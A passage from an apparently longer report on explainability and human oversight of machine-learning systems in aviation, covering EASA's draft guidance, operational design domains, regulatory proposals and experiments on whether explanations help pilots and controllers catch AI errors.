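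The manufacturer specifies what the data should represent by declaring an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the learned part of the system is meant to work. The adviser's ODD might cover certain regions, aircraft weights and kinds of failure, and require weather reports less than an hour old. EASA wants the system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD in both range and distribution. The distribution check matters if an airline starts flying polar routes. Every wind and temperature might still be within the declared range, but the adviser would receive combinations that were rare in its training data.

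For a crew, the ODD works somewhat like two modes, inside and outside. EASA wants training to include procedures for the monitor's warnings and users to learn of unsafe conditions in time to act. If the adviser reports that it is outside its ODD, the pilots can ignore its ranking of airports and choose one themselves.

A pilot learns much less from knowing that the adviser is inside its ODD than from knowing which mode an autopilot is in. A pilot who knows that the autopilot is in altitude hold knows what it will do, whereas being inside the ODD means only that the manufacturer has evidence of a certain level of performance. If the adviser's first choice is acceptable in 999 cases out of 1,000, the pilot cannot use the ODD to identify the one case in which it isn't.

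The boundary can also be hard to draw. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, point out that experts can often state the range of a single quantity, but that connections between quantities can be almost impossible to define beforehand, especially when they depend on something like weather. They therefore build the ODD from recorded conditions. Each record *i* gives a new condition *x* a score αᵢ(*x*) between 0 and 1, which falls as *x* gets further from the record. The combined score is

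α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*))(1 − α₂(*x*)) … (1 − α_N(*x*)).

A condition counts as inside the ODD if its combined score reaches a chosen threshold. For example, if two nearby records give scores of 0.5 and 0.4 and the rest give 0, the combined score is 1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.7, so the condition is inside if the threshold is 0.6. Known examples from outside the ODD must score below a second, lower limit, and the method reduces the influence of nearby records until these examples do.

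This gives engineers a boundary they can calculate, and it can follow the data more closely than a table of ranges can. But a pilot cannot learn a boundary that depends on thousands of records. The more accurately engineers draw the ODD this way, the more the crew has to depend on the monitor to know whether they are inside it.

### Six levels of authority

EASA decides how much a system must explain based on how the system shares decisions and actions with its user. Issue 2 of the concept paper has three main levels, each with two parts. The table applies them to versions of the diversion adviser.

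| Level | Who decides and acts | What the adviser might do | What EASA expects it to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | The user, with better information | Mark airports where the weather is getting worse | Nothing beyond existing requirements |
| 1B, assistance | The user, with help in choosing | Rank the airports | Enough to support the user's decision |
| 2A, cooperation | The system can act within a fixed division of tasks, and the user can override it | Enter the route to the chosen airport and prepare the approach | Its decisions and actions, so that the user can work with it |
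| 2B, collaboration | As in 2A, but the two share a goal and can change plans and tasks together | Discuss the options with a pilot who is flying alone | Enough for the two to negotiate |
| 3A, supervised automation | The system, though a user can step in when necessary | Divert one of several drones that a person supervises from the ground | Enough for the user to decide whether to override it |
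| 3B, full automation | The system alone | Divert an aircraft with no human supervisor | Nothing, because there is no user |

EASA considers CS 25.1302 and its guidance sufficient for Level 1A systems. EASA gives the example of a system that visually detects other aircraft and indicates them to the crew. It reasons that such a system changes neither the pilot's task nor how the pilot interacts with the equipment, so it needs no special explanations.

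This reasoning covers the interaction but does little to address the errors. A conventional collision-avoidance display shows only aircraft with a working transponder, a radio that replies to signals from other aircraft. A pilot can learn that condition and look out more carefully where small aircraft fly without transponders. A camera-based detector, however, might miss an aircraft because of an unusual combination of haze, background and viewing angle that nobody can describe beforehand. The crew can learn that the display may be empty when aircraft are nearby, but not when this is most likely to happen. The applicant must still show under paragraph (c) that the detector's behaviour is predictable, and EASA's guidance for Level 1A does not explain how to do this for errors whose conditions cannot be identified beforehand.

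The levels therefore depend on a system's authority rather than on how hard it is to understand. EASA would expect explanations from a simple learned adviser at Level 1B but not from a far more complicated detector at Level 1A. This makes sense if explanations are meant to support decisions, since the detector gives the pilot no proposal to accept or reject, but less sense if they are meant to make up for lost predictability.

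### Two audiences for an explanation

EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability. Operational explainability gives the end user understandable information on how the system came to its result. Development explainability makes the machine-learning model understandable to its developers, the certification authority, maintenance staff and accident investigators. EASA separates the two because details of a model's inner workings may be very useful to a developer but meaningless to a pilot.

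For the second audience, the applicant has to choose methods of explaining the model or its outputs. Local approximation fits a much simpler model to the network's behaviour around a single case, while a saliency map shows which parts of an image influenced the result most. EASA also wants the applicant to provide a way to record the system's inputs, outputs and interactions with the user. Airlines and manufacturers can use these records to watch for deviations and for gradual changes in the inputs. An airborne system also needs memory that can survive a crash, so that the records are available after an accident.

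An investigator with such a recording could rerun the adviser and get the same bad ranking. This would rule out a hardware fault but would not show which pattern in 200,000 diversions produced the ranking. Investigators of the 737 MAX accidents could trace the repeated nose-down commands to conditions that Boeing had written into MCAS. An investigator studying the adviser would have to test possible explanations by changing the inputs one at a time.

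The applicant first has to decide how much explanation the crew needs for each output that matters to its tasks. One such output might be an adviser's ranking that puts Airport B first after one hydraulic system has failed, although Airport A is 15 minutes closer. EASA lists five attributes of a good operational explanation: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity.

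**Understandability.** The explanation must have "a clear and unambiguous form", which is close to the wording of paragraph (b) of CS 25.1302. "Crosswind 28 knots at A, 12 at B" meets this standard, but a list of 30 numerical weights does not, even if it describes the calculation more completely.

**Relevance.** An explanation is relevant if the user can use it to assess whether the decision or action is appropriate. EASA suggests six kinds of information that could help:

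- the goal, such as landing as soon as is safe
- the assumptions and context of the training, such as a lack of data on winter diversions
- the reasoning in this case, including how much weight each factor received
- the circumstances the system considered, such as the failed hydraulics
- any trade-off, such as accepting a longer flight for a longer runway
- the sources of the data, such as which weather report it used

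The last item may be the most useful because a crew can check it. If the other pilot has a newer weather report showing only 10 knots of crosswind at Airport A, the crew has good reason to reconsider the ranking.

**Level of abstraction.** EASA acknowledges that a detailed explanation may give the crew a better understanding but takes effort to absorb, while a very short one may leave them without enough information to judge the advice. The applicant has to consider the user's expertise, the urgency of the situation and how much users generally trust the system. EASA also wants users to be able to adjust the level of detail where the system allows customisation.

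EASA expects that someone who trusts the system may accept less detail, and that someone who doubts it may ask for more. This probably describes what people want, but it is risky as a design rule, because the pilots most likely to accept a bad ranking would see the fewest reasons to question it. A safer design would show every pilot the facts that could overturn the recommendation and let them choose how much else to see.

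**Timeliness.** EASA counts what users are told before a flight as explanation. It calls the knowledge they gain in training "latent explainability", because they can use it later to work out for themselves why the system did something. During a flight, the system should explain an action that affects the operation before taking it. In EASA's example, a system that can lower the landing gear should inform the crew first, because the gear changes the aircraft's performance. Users should also be able to ask for more detail when they need it.

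When time is critical, however, EASA sees no need for or benefit in a real-time explanation. This is reasonable, since a pilot with five seconds to act cannot study the trade-offs between two airports. But it means explanations are least available in some of the situations where a wrong output could do the most harm. The crew then has to rely on training, and the manufacturer's evidence has to be good enough without relying on the crew's judgement.

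**Validity.** EASA's only sentence on this attribute says that the applicant should ensure the explanation is valid. EASA suggests ways to show the other four attributes, but not this one. Yet validity may be the hardest of the five to achieve. The adviser might explain that it ranked Airport A lower because of the crosswind when the real cause was the pattern of past night closures. The crosswind figures would be correct and the explanation would look sensible, so a pilot who checked the figures would gain confidence in a ranking that had little to do with the crosswind.

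EASA allows applicants to use development explainability methods for operational explanations, which makes this problem more likely. A local approximation is a separate model of the network, so it can give the wrong reason for what the network did. Whether even accurate explanations help people catch bad advice is a separate question that has to be tested by experiment.

EASA also wants the system to show a confidence level with its output, based on measurement or on a calculation of uncertainty. For this to be useful, rankings shown with 90% confidence should turn out to be good about nine times in ten. Even then, the crew cannot tell from the confidence level whether a particular ranking is one of the bad ones.

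### From predicting to judging

Operational explainability continues the old distinction between behaviour and functional logic in one respect, by keeping the engineers' view of the system separate from the crew's. Pilots still do not need to know the code, or the weights. The crew's tasks still determine what belongs in the crew's view.

But EASA now wants the crew's share of the information to serve a different purpose. Under paragraph (c), explaining "why" mainly meant stating a condition, which let a pilot predict what the same button would do next time. An explanation such as "B is better because of the crosswind at A" helps the pilot judge the current ranking but not predict the next one, because the network may treat the same crosswind differently when the fuel or the failure is different.

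One of EASA's reasons for operational explainability is still to help users anticipate the system's behaviour, as well as understand its decisions. Latent explainability is close to what airline training already provides, and explaining the ODD's limits can help a crew predict when the adviser will be unreliable. The new guidance extends the old approach in these cases.

EASA asks that the adviser show how it arrived at each individual ranking, because the crew can no longer work out the answer from a few conditions learned in training. The older guidance on § 25.1302 does not call for displays to show how a system decided. The crew also has more work to do, since a pilot has to assess each recommendation from an unpredictable adviser, often with less information than the adviser had. With an autopilot the pilot can predict, the pilot only needs to notice when it does something else.

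### Rules still in draft

None of this is a general requirement for applicants yet. But EASA can use its concept papers in individual projects, and it wrote in its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) that it was already applying earlier versions through special conditions.

On 10 November 2025, EASA published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07. Its full title, given in Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), covers "detailed specifications" on AI trustworthiness, acceptable means of compliance and guidance. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) lists assurance, human factors and ethics for data-driven systems as part of the proposal's scope. EASA presents the proposal as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It moves the subject from a concept paper towards regulatory text, but it is a general framework for all of aviation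 and does not itself amend the rules for flight decks.

A second proposal is supposed to connect the framework to the existing rules for each part of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that EASA planned it for 2026. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) listed the first proposal among its recent work but did not mention a second. Until the second proposal becomes law, an applicant whose advisory system learned from data has to combine a flight deck rule that does not mention explanations with AI guidance that is not yet part of that rule.

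Meanwhile, EASA published Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it covers Level 3, which Issue 2 had left for later. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from an explicit store of knowledge. Issue 2 had concentrated on supervised learning, where each training example comes with the right answer, and had only a first set of objectives for unsupervised learning.

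*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, also describes a new Level 0 for systems that process information in the background without interacting directly with a user. The division between operational and development explainability remains. EASA now openly calls the declared domain a "proxy" for tracing behaviour to requirements. An applicant can show that an output occurred under conditions for which it has evidence, but not which requirement produced the output.

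According to the same post, Proposed Issue 3 has two forms of oversight for Level 3. In remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent system does the monitoring instead of a person. Delegated oversight is a much bigger change than improving the explanation, because it removes the human user who was meant to understand it. Engineers would have to show that the overseeing system detects the other system's mistakes and that the two do not fail under the same conditions.

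The post also describes a possible reduction of one assurance level for AI that makes operations safer overall. The reduction would have limits and would never apply to the most catastrophic failures. In Issue 2, EASA had ruled out any reduction for the parts of a system that contain machine learning. A proven safety benefit is a good reason to want a system in service, but it doesn't make the system's remaining errors easier for a crew to recognise, so it does little to justify asking for less evidence about them.

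The FAA has published less detail than EASA. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles and planned work, but has no comparable list of objectives for explanations. The FAA wants to work within existing aviation rules, start with less critical uses and rely on standards agreed with industry. It distinguishes "learned" AI, whose behaviour stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes both agencies' guidance as initial. Barr and Imroz (2025), in *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation industry*, judged that American legislation on AI lagged behind Europe's. A joint European and American standards group may bring the two approaches closer. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* gives December 2026 as the target date for the group's standard,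 ED-324.

The agencies also describe AI differently. The FAA warns against personifying it and wants people to remain responsible for it as they are for any other tool. EASA writes that AI-based systems "will soon become teammates". This difference could affect designs. A designer who sees the diversion adviser as a tool will probably try to simplify its behaviour, while one who sees it as a colleague may put more effort into its explanations.

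### The pilots' objection

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses in aviation. In *Navigating the Runway*, Halldale's article on the EASA proposal, the ECA defines these as systems whose inputs, processing and decisions people cannot understand or track. It wants AI to meet the same standards as any other system and decision-making authority to remain solely with humans. It also worries that a system at the edge of its operational design domain (ODD) might stop answering, or invent an answer without telling the user.

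Doubts about AI extend beyond pilots. About two-thirds of the aviation professionals in an EASA survey rejected at least one proposed use of AI, according to Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI*.

The ECA's objection is more convincing if it means that nobody can understand the system than if it means only that the crew cannot. Pilots have never had to read the code of present autopilots, so an objection based only on the crew's understanding would count against those too. But when a conventional autopilot does something wrong, an engineer can usually find the responsible logic, change it and explain the change to crews. There may be nobody who can do this for a neural network, in which case crews cannot rely on someone else's understanding in place of their own.

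EASA asks the manufacturer to provide evidence about the data and the training, declare an operational design domain (ODD) and monitor the system in service. Where the system's inner workings cannot be understood well enough, EASA also asks for measures against the remaining risk. Under Issue 2, it will at first restrict supervised learning to parts below the two highest assurance levels, which are for equipment whose errors could contribute to the most severe failures. The limit for unsupervised learning is lower still.

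The monitor addresses the ECA's worry about the edge of the ODD, provided it detects the edge reliably. It cannot detect a wrong answer to an ordinary-looking question inside the ODD. The limit on assurance levels is meant to keep such an answer from being disastrous, but it depends on an assumption about the crew. The manufacturer of the diversion adviser might rate a bad ranking as a minor problem because it expects pilots to notice and choose another airport. Boeing made the same kind of assumption about MCAS when it rated an unwanted activation as "major". If pilots get used to accepting the first airport on the list, the rating will be wrong and the adviser will have received too little scrutiny.

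EASA's protections are more persuasive where the crew can check the output without knowing how the system produced it. Pilots can compare two airports by weather, runway length and flying time, as they did before they had an adviser. This lets them reject a dangerous airport, though they may not find the best one. They cannot check the visual traffic detector this way, because confirming that it has missed nothing would mean searching the whole sky. The ECA's objection is therefore stronger against the detector, although EASA places the detector at the lowest level of Issue 2 and does not require it to explain its output.

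EASA told Halldale that its proposal does not permit certified systems to keep learning during operations. Manufacturers would retrain them on the ground and release new versions through a controlled process, which protects crews from an adviser that changes from one flight to the next. When engineers change a conventional autopilot, they can tell pilots which conditions are different, but they may not be able to do so after retraining the adviser. It might handle winter diversions better and also rank airports differently in a few summer cases that nobody thought to test. A pilot with years of experience of the old version would have no way of knowing which parts of that experience still applied.

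## Whether explanations help people supervise AI

A pilot can learn from a description of the diversion adviser's behaviour when it tends to be wrong and its level of confidence. An account of a result covers how the adviser arrived at a particular ranking, such as how much weight it gave to the crosswind at Airport A.

*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) comes from HAIKU, a European project with a prototype cockpit assistant for choosing a new destination. It argues that pilots will not be able to follow such a system's reasoning, however much theoretical training they get, unless the system also provides explanations. This is probably true, but following the reasoning is only one way for a pilot to recognise a bad ranking and reject it. Researchers have tested both explanations and other information that might reveal errors on people who had to decide, case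 by case, whether to accept a machine's answer.

### Learning where a system fails

Bansal, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had online workers play inspectors on an assembly line. In each round, an AI called Marvin judged whether an object was defective, and the worker could accept its verdict or check the object independently. Accepting a correct verdict earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and checking earned nothing. If *p* is the probability that Marvin is right, accepting pays only when

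4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* > 0.8.

To do well, the workers therefore had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, not just its overall accuracy. They could learn this only from the feedback after each round.

Bansal and colleagues call the division between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. Workers did better when the boundary was simple, meaning that it depended on few features of the object, and when it was consistent. If the AI fails on every small red object, a worker can learn to check those, but if it fails on only some of them, the worker has to check them all or risk missing errors. A team may therefore do better with a less accurate AI whose error boundary people can learn.

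In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), the same group studied what happens when engineers retrain a system that people already know. They measured an update's compatibility with users' experience by dividing the number of cases both versions get right by the number the old version got right. Suppose the old diversion adviser was right in 900 cases out of 1,000 and the new one is right in 940, but 45 of its 60 errors are in cases the old one got right. The compatibility looks high at 855/900, or 0.95, but three-quarters of the new version's errors are in cases where pilots have learned to trust the adviser.

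In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, an update that made the AI more accurate but introduced new errors made people and AI perform worse together. They proposed penalising new errors during training, and found on several datasets that this could gain some compatibility with the earlier version with little loss of accuracy. The manufacturer of a retrained adviser can therefore measure compatibility, but only on the cases in its test set.

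People can be told where an AI is accurate and where it fails, so they don't have to discover this themselves. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) told people how an AI performed on particular groups of cases. Their 225 participants detected fake reviews or classified satellite images or birds with an AI's help. The descriptions could improve the combined accuracy of person and AI, because people caught more of the AI's failures and relied on it more where it was accurate.

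However, someone first has to find the groups of cases where the system fails, and a group is useful only if people can recognise the cases that belong to it. "It ranks airports too low if they used to close at night" would help a pilot. A list of failures helps less if it doesn't include the conditions under which they occur. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives such a list for air traffic control tools: a tool may solve one conflict between aircraft but introduce another, or it may lack information that the controller has. A controller who has read the list knows what errors to look for, but not which proposals are likely to contain them.

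*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an experiment in which online workers guessed people's incomes from census data with an AI's help. Showing the AI's confidence led people to trust it more when it was more likely to be right, while explanations of individual predictions did not. But showing its confidence did not make the final decisions more accurate. People can know that the AI's confidence is low in a case and still have no better answer themselves.

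### Explanations and wrong advice

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output when the person could have known it was wrong. Explanations can increase it, even though one would expect a bad answer to come with a bad reason. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews or answer law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct, and did not improve joint performance beyond what showing the AI's confidence had achieved.

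Acceptance is therefore a poor measure of supervision. Suppose 950 of the diversion adviser's next 1,000 rankings are good and 50 are bad, and crews accept 80% of each. They accept 760 good rankings and 40 bad ones. If explanations raise acceptance to 90% for both, crews accept 855 good rankings and 45 bad ones. The average result may well improve because crews override fewer good rankings, but they also accept five more bad ones.

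Showing people the whole mechanism can fail too. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Some could see exactly how the model calculated its answer. They were better at predicting the model's estimates when the model was simple, but they were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers overloaded them. These results give reason to doubt that helping people predict a system will also help them judge its output.

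Explanations help when they make an answer easy to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked people to find a maze's exit with the help of an AI's suggestion. Tracing the route through a large maze takes effort, and many people just accepted the suggestion. When the AI drew its route, they could quickly see whether it passed through a wall, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Similarly, a pilot can check the weather report behind a ranking of diversion airports, but can't check a list of weights this way.

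*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to do better than people alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Whether the AI gave explanations or a confidence level made no reliable difference to how well the combination did.

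This is evidence against explanations as a general remedy, but it is weaker evidence against human supervision, because the comparison uses average performance. An airline keeps a pilot in charge of the adviser mainly to catch the rare ranking that would endanger the aircraft, and it might accept slightly worse choices on ordinary days in exchange. Few of these experiments could show whether people provide that protection, since they usually treated all errors as equally serious.

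### Professionals instead of online workers

Most of this research tested people who had no training in the task and risked only a few cents. The findings may not apply to controllers, who know what a good solution looks like and are held responsible for a bad one.

Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays, with no real patient at risk. Without help, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73% of the time. A normal AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations that highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had used. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points despite their training, or by 9.1 with explanations. This difference was not statistically significant, even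 though the highlighting could have shown the clinicians that the model was using the wrong parts of the X-ray.

Air traffic controllers have reacted differently. In an experiment published in 2022, Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, worked with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the data of 32. Each controller supervised simulated traffic in which two aircraft were heading for the same point, and an AI agent advised a new heading for one of them. The controller could accept the heading, adjust it or choose another solution. Each controller did this 18 times, with advice that varied in how closely it matched the controller's own habits and in how much it revealed:

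- a line showing the advised heading
- the line and a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict
- the line, the diagram and a text that included the separation distance the advice aimed for

The amount of information had no reliable overall effect on any measure, including acceptance, understanding, workload and response time. If anything, the controllers responded less favourably to advice that revealed more. Westin and colleagues' explanation is that controllers differ in how much separation they like to leave between aircraft, and the text made it easy to see when the advice left a different amount. In one Italian scenario with the full explanation, the half of the group whose preference was closer to the optimised advice typically kept the advised separation, while the other half typically changed it by 2.57 nautical miles.

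Novices often treated an explanation as a reason to agree, but some controllers seem to have used it to find grounds for disagreement, as a supervisor should. However, the optimised advice aimed for a separation of between 6.6 and 10.7 miles, and the usual minimum is five, so controllers who changed it were following a preference. This experiment doesn't show whether they would have caught an unsafe heading.

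Hurter, Degas and colleagues, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (2024), compared three displays with 21 participants, about half of them students and the rest mostly instructors. An algorithm proposed a solution to a conflict. One display showed only the solution. A heat map added the safe and dangerous paths that the algorithm had explored, and a storyboard showed the solution step by step with an alternative and the latest moment to act. Participants then rated statements from 1 to 5:

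| Statement | Solution only | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution was easy to understand (easy conflicts) | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| The solution was easy to understand (hard conflicts) | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| I understand why the system proposed it (easy conflicts) | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| I understand why the system proposed it (hard conflicts) | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| The tool is clear and understandable | 3.67 | 3.22 | 2.56 |
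| I felt confident when using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |

The explanations made the solution harder to understand and did not improve people's sense of why the algorithm had chosen it. They may have made people slightly more confident. All these averages are multiples of one ninth, so they probably describe nine people rather than all 21, and small differences mean little. The averages also reflect opinions, and people in the apartment experiments could have rated the visible model highly and still missed its mistakes.

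When explanations fail to help, their content may be as much to blame as the idea of explaining. In a related task described in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025), air traffic controllers saw bar charts of the factors behind a predicted take-off delay. They complained about all three charting methods because the charts did not show why the chosen factors mattered to their work.

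The objection about low stakes also applies to simulators, and it does not clearly show that professionals would do better in real work. Real danger should make people more careful. But experiments contain many errors in a short time, while a system in service may go months without a serious one, and Bainbridge argued that people struggle to stay attentive when monitoring reliable automation. Laboratory studies could therefore be underestimating over-reliance.

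### Controllers judge two agents

The most detailed recent work with professionals comes from Project Bluebird, a partnership of the British air traffic service NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. The project has built two agents that control simulated traffic. Hawk follows a decision tree based on interviews with experts. Falcon plans a path for every aircraft and keeps adjusting the plans to find safe, efficient ones. Neither is a neural network trained on examples, so both should be easier to understand than the diversion adviser.

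Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, put two agents, Falcon and Hawk, through a version of the course that NATS gives its trainee controllers. In each round, an agent controlled traffic in three 30-minute exercises that its developers had not seen. An instructor observed each run and wrote a report, and a certified assessor then passed or failed the agent on safety, controlling, planning and coordination (handing aircraft to neighbouring sectors as agreed). In January 2025, Falcon passed only on coordination and Hawk failed on all four. A revised Hawk retook the test in August and passed on everything except safety.

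The safety grades show that trained observers can find risks by watching behaviour. Falcon never let two aircraft get too close, yet the assessor failed it because it had not always ensured that they would stay apart. Controllers learn to give instructions that remain safe even if a pilot responds late or the wind changes. An agent that relies on its prediction of where the aircraft will be can keep them apart in every run and still leave no margin for a wrong prediction. The assessor's comments on Hawk describe six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe clearance, again without any loss of separation.

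The instructors' judgements were also fairly consistent. In a separate test, at least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.64, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is complete agreement. They agreed about as well on agents as on people. The reports were specific enough for Hawk's developers to act on. After criticism of Hawk's planning, the developers changed it to identify conflicts earlier, and the next report recorded the improvement.

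Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, explored whether it helps controllers to see what an agent takes into account. Controllers thought aloud while they watched two agents, Hawk and Falcon. When a controller selected an aircraft, the display marked the other aircraft that the agent treated as relevant and listed recent instructions. For Falcon, it also drew the planned paths. The findings are preliminary because they rest on the controllers' comments, and the paper reports no measure of performance and doesn't state how many controllers took part.

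Marking the relevant aircraft helped the controllers diagnose mistakes. In one case, Hawk treated a slower aircraft ahead as a risk, although the one behind was gaining at only 12 knots, which the controllers considered "basically nothing". The display showed which aircraft Hawk was responding to, and from their own knowledge the controllers could tell that it was too cautious when one aircraft was catching up with another. They could use that description of its behaviour next time.

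Controllers could not always understand the agents. Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that the controllers would have returned to its own navigation, and they could not work out why. Falcon showed far more of what it planned to do, but its joint plan for many aircraft was "a lot to interpret". Procter and colleagues also found that controllers could understand an agent and consider it safe but still not trust it, because it did not control traffic the way a good controller would. Their trust fell as they saw the same failing again. Procter and Rouncefield (2025) observed and interviewed working and trainee controllers for *Trustworthy AI*, and similarly describe trust as something people achieve and maintain in everyday work with their tools.

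The observers in both Bluebird studies could give the agent their full attention because they had no traffic of their own to handle. A supervisor in service would not have that advantage, and a controller who looks up from other work may not notice that aircraft stayed separated only by luck.

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes a general trade-off between optimising methods, which perform well but are hard to verify and explain, and rules, which are transparent but rarely check safety under uncertainty. The paper proposes Mallard, an agent that follows rules but plans ahead. Hawk's grades support the paper's concern about rules, since the agent that controllers found easier to read still failed on safety.

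Kent and colleagues count reinforcement learning among the methods that are hard to explain. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, trained a small network to steer one aircraft across a 40-by-40-nautical-mile square with a circular no-fly zone in the middle. At each step the network could turn the aircraft five degrees left or right or keep it straight. To explain its choices, they calculated how much a slight change in each input would change the network's estimate of future reward, and showed the results as bars. In a sample flight, the coordinates of the no-fly zone affected this estimate most as the aircraft passed the zone, and the target affected it most towards the end.

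No controller took part, so the pattern, though it looks sensible, is not evidence that the bars would help anyone supervise the agent better. The bars also don't show whether the aircraft will clear the zone, which is what a controller would most want to know. In the setup described, the zone is always in the same place, so the network never had to learn what a change in the zone's coordinates would mean. A tall bar for those coordinates therefore need not mean that the network was taking the zone into account.

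### The cost in time and attention

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) reviews 17 experiments on displays that reveal more about an automated system. The review found a promising effect on performance and situation awareness, without extra mental workload, when people responded to a system's proposals or supervised it. The results varied with the task and with how well designers had built the information into the main display.

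These findings are more favourable than those from the controller experiments, perhaps partly because many of the "transparent" displays studied combine the system's reasons with its goals, the outcome it expects and how uncertain it is. If such a display helps, the operator may have benefited from the predicted outcome rather than the reasons.

The time explanations take is a more definite drawback. Hurter and colleagues gave participants up to a minute with each explanation and did not let them move on for the first 30 seconds. Drawing on that experiment and the one by Westin and colleagues, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) recommend transparency for tasks without time pressure, such as planning, in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*. When time is short, they suggest, the separation that the advice aims for would be enough, which a controller can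 quickly check against the radar. They also write that an effective system does not necessarily need transparency. This is fair for controllers' acceptance of good advice, but it does not help with advice that is wrong.

A description of where a system fails also takes time to learn, but people can learn it before a shift. The live display then only has to flag cases from groups where the system is weak. People forget the description over time, as they do any training, and part of it may become obsolete when the system is retrained.

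Controllers mostly want explanations afterwards. Fennedy and colleagues interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries for two to three and a half hours each, and asked them to imagine an AI proposing a solution in busy traffic. All eight wanted explanations to help them write reports later, and seven wanted them to justify decisions to a supervisor. They ranked these two purposes as the least important of the 11 discussed and safety as the most important, but with so few people the differences were not statistically reliable. Six wanted to know why the AI treated two similar conflicts differently. During live work, several preferred brief, optional explanations, such as highlighting the relevant traffic when the controller presses a "Why?" button.

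Five of the eight controllers saw no need for an explanation when they doubted the system, partly because they would doubt the explanation too. When the AI's proposal matched their own assessment, all eight would accept it, and seven would not need a reason. Accepting it without a reason saves time, and the agreement is good evidence if the two judgements are independent. They may not be, because both could rest on the same wrong wind data, or the controller may have formed an opinion only after seeing the proposal.

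Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways of making people think before accepting an AI's answer, such as having them decide before seeing its suggestion. In an experiment where 199 participants chose substitutes for ingredients in meals, people using these designs accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who received ordinary explanations, but liked the designs less. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend the opposite order for controllers, who would see the advice before deciding what to do. This saves a busy controller from solving the conflict twice, but leaves them without a solution of their own to compare with the advice.

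## How other fields set the requirement

Outside aviation, the person in charge of an automated system may be a recruiter, a doctor, a soldier or someone who has just hired a car. Regulators in these fields have had to decide who must understand the system, what they must understand, who must prove that they can understand it, and how.

### Europe's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets its most detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI safety components in products such as medical devices, and programs that rank job applicants. If a software firm sells a ranking program to a supermarket chain, the firm is the "provider", the chain is the "deployer", and the recruiter who checks the rankings is the person assigned to oversight.

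The European Commission's pages *Article 13* and *Article 14* give the two central articles as they stood on 27 July 2026. Under Article 13, a high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Transparency here means that people can see something of how the system works, whereas the FAA uses the word in the opposite sense. The instructions must state what the system is for, how accurate it was in testing, and which known circumstances could make it less accurate. The recruiter might learn, for example, that the program does badly with applicants who have changed careers. Cabrera, Perer and Hong found that descriptions of this kind could help people catch an AI's failures.

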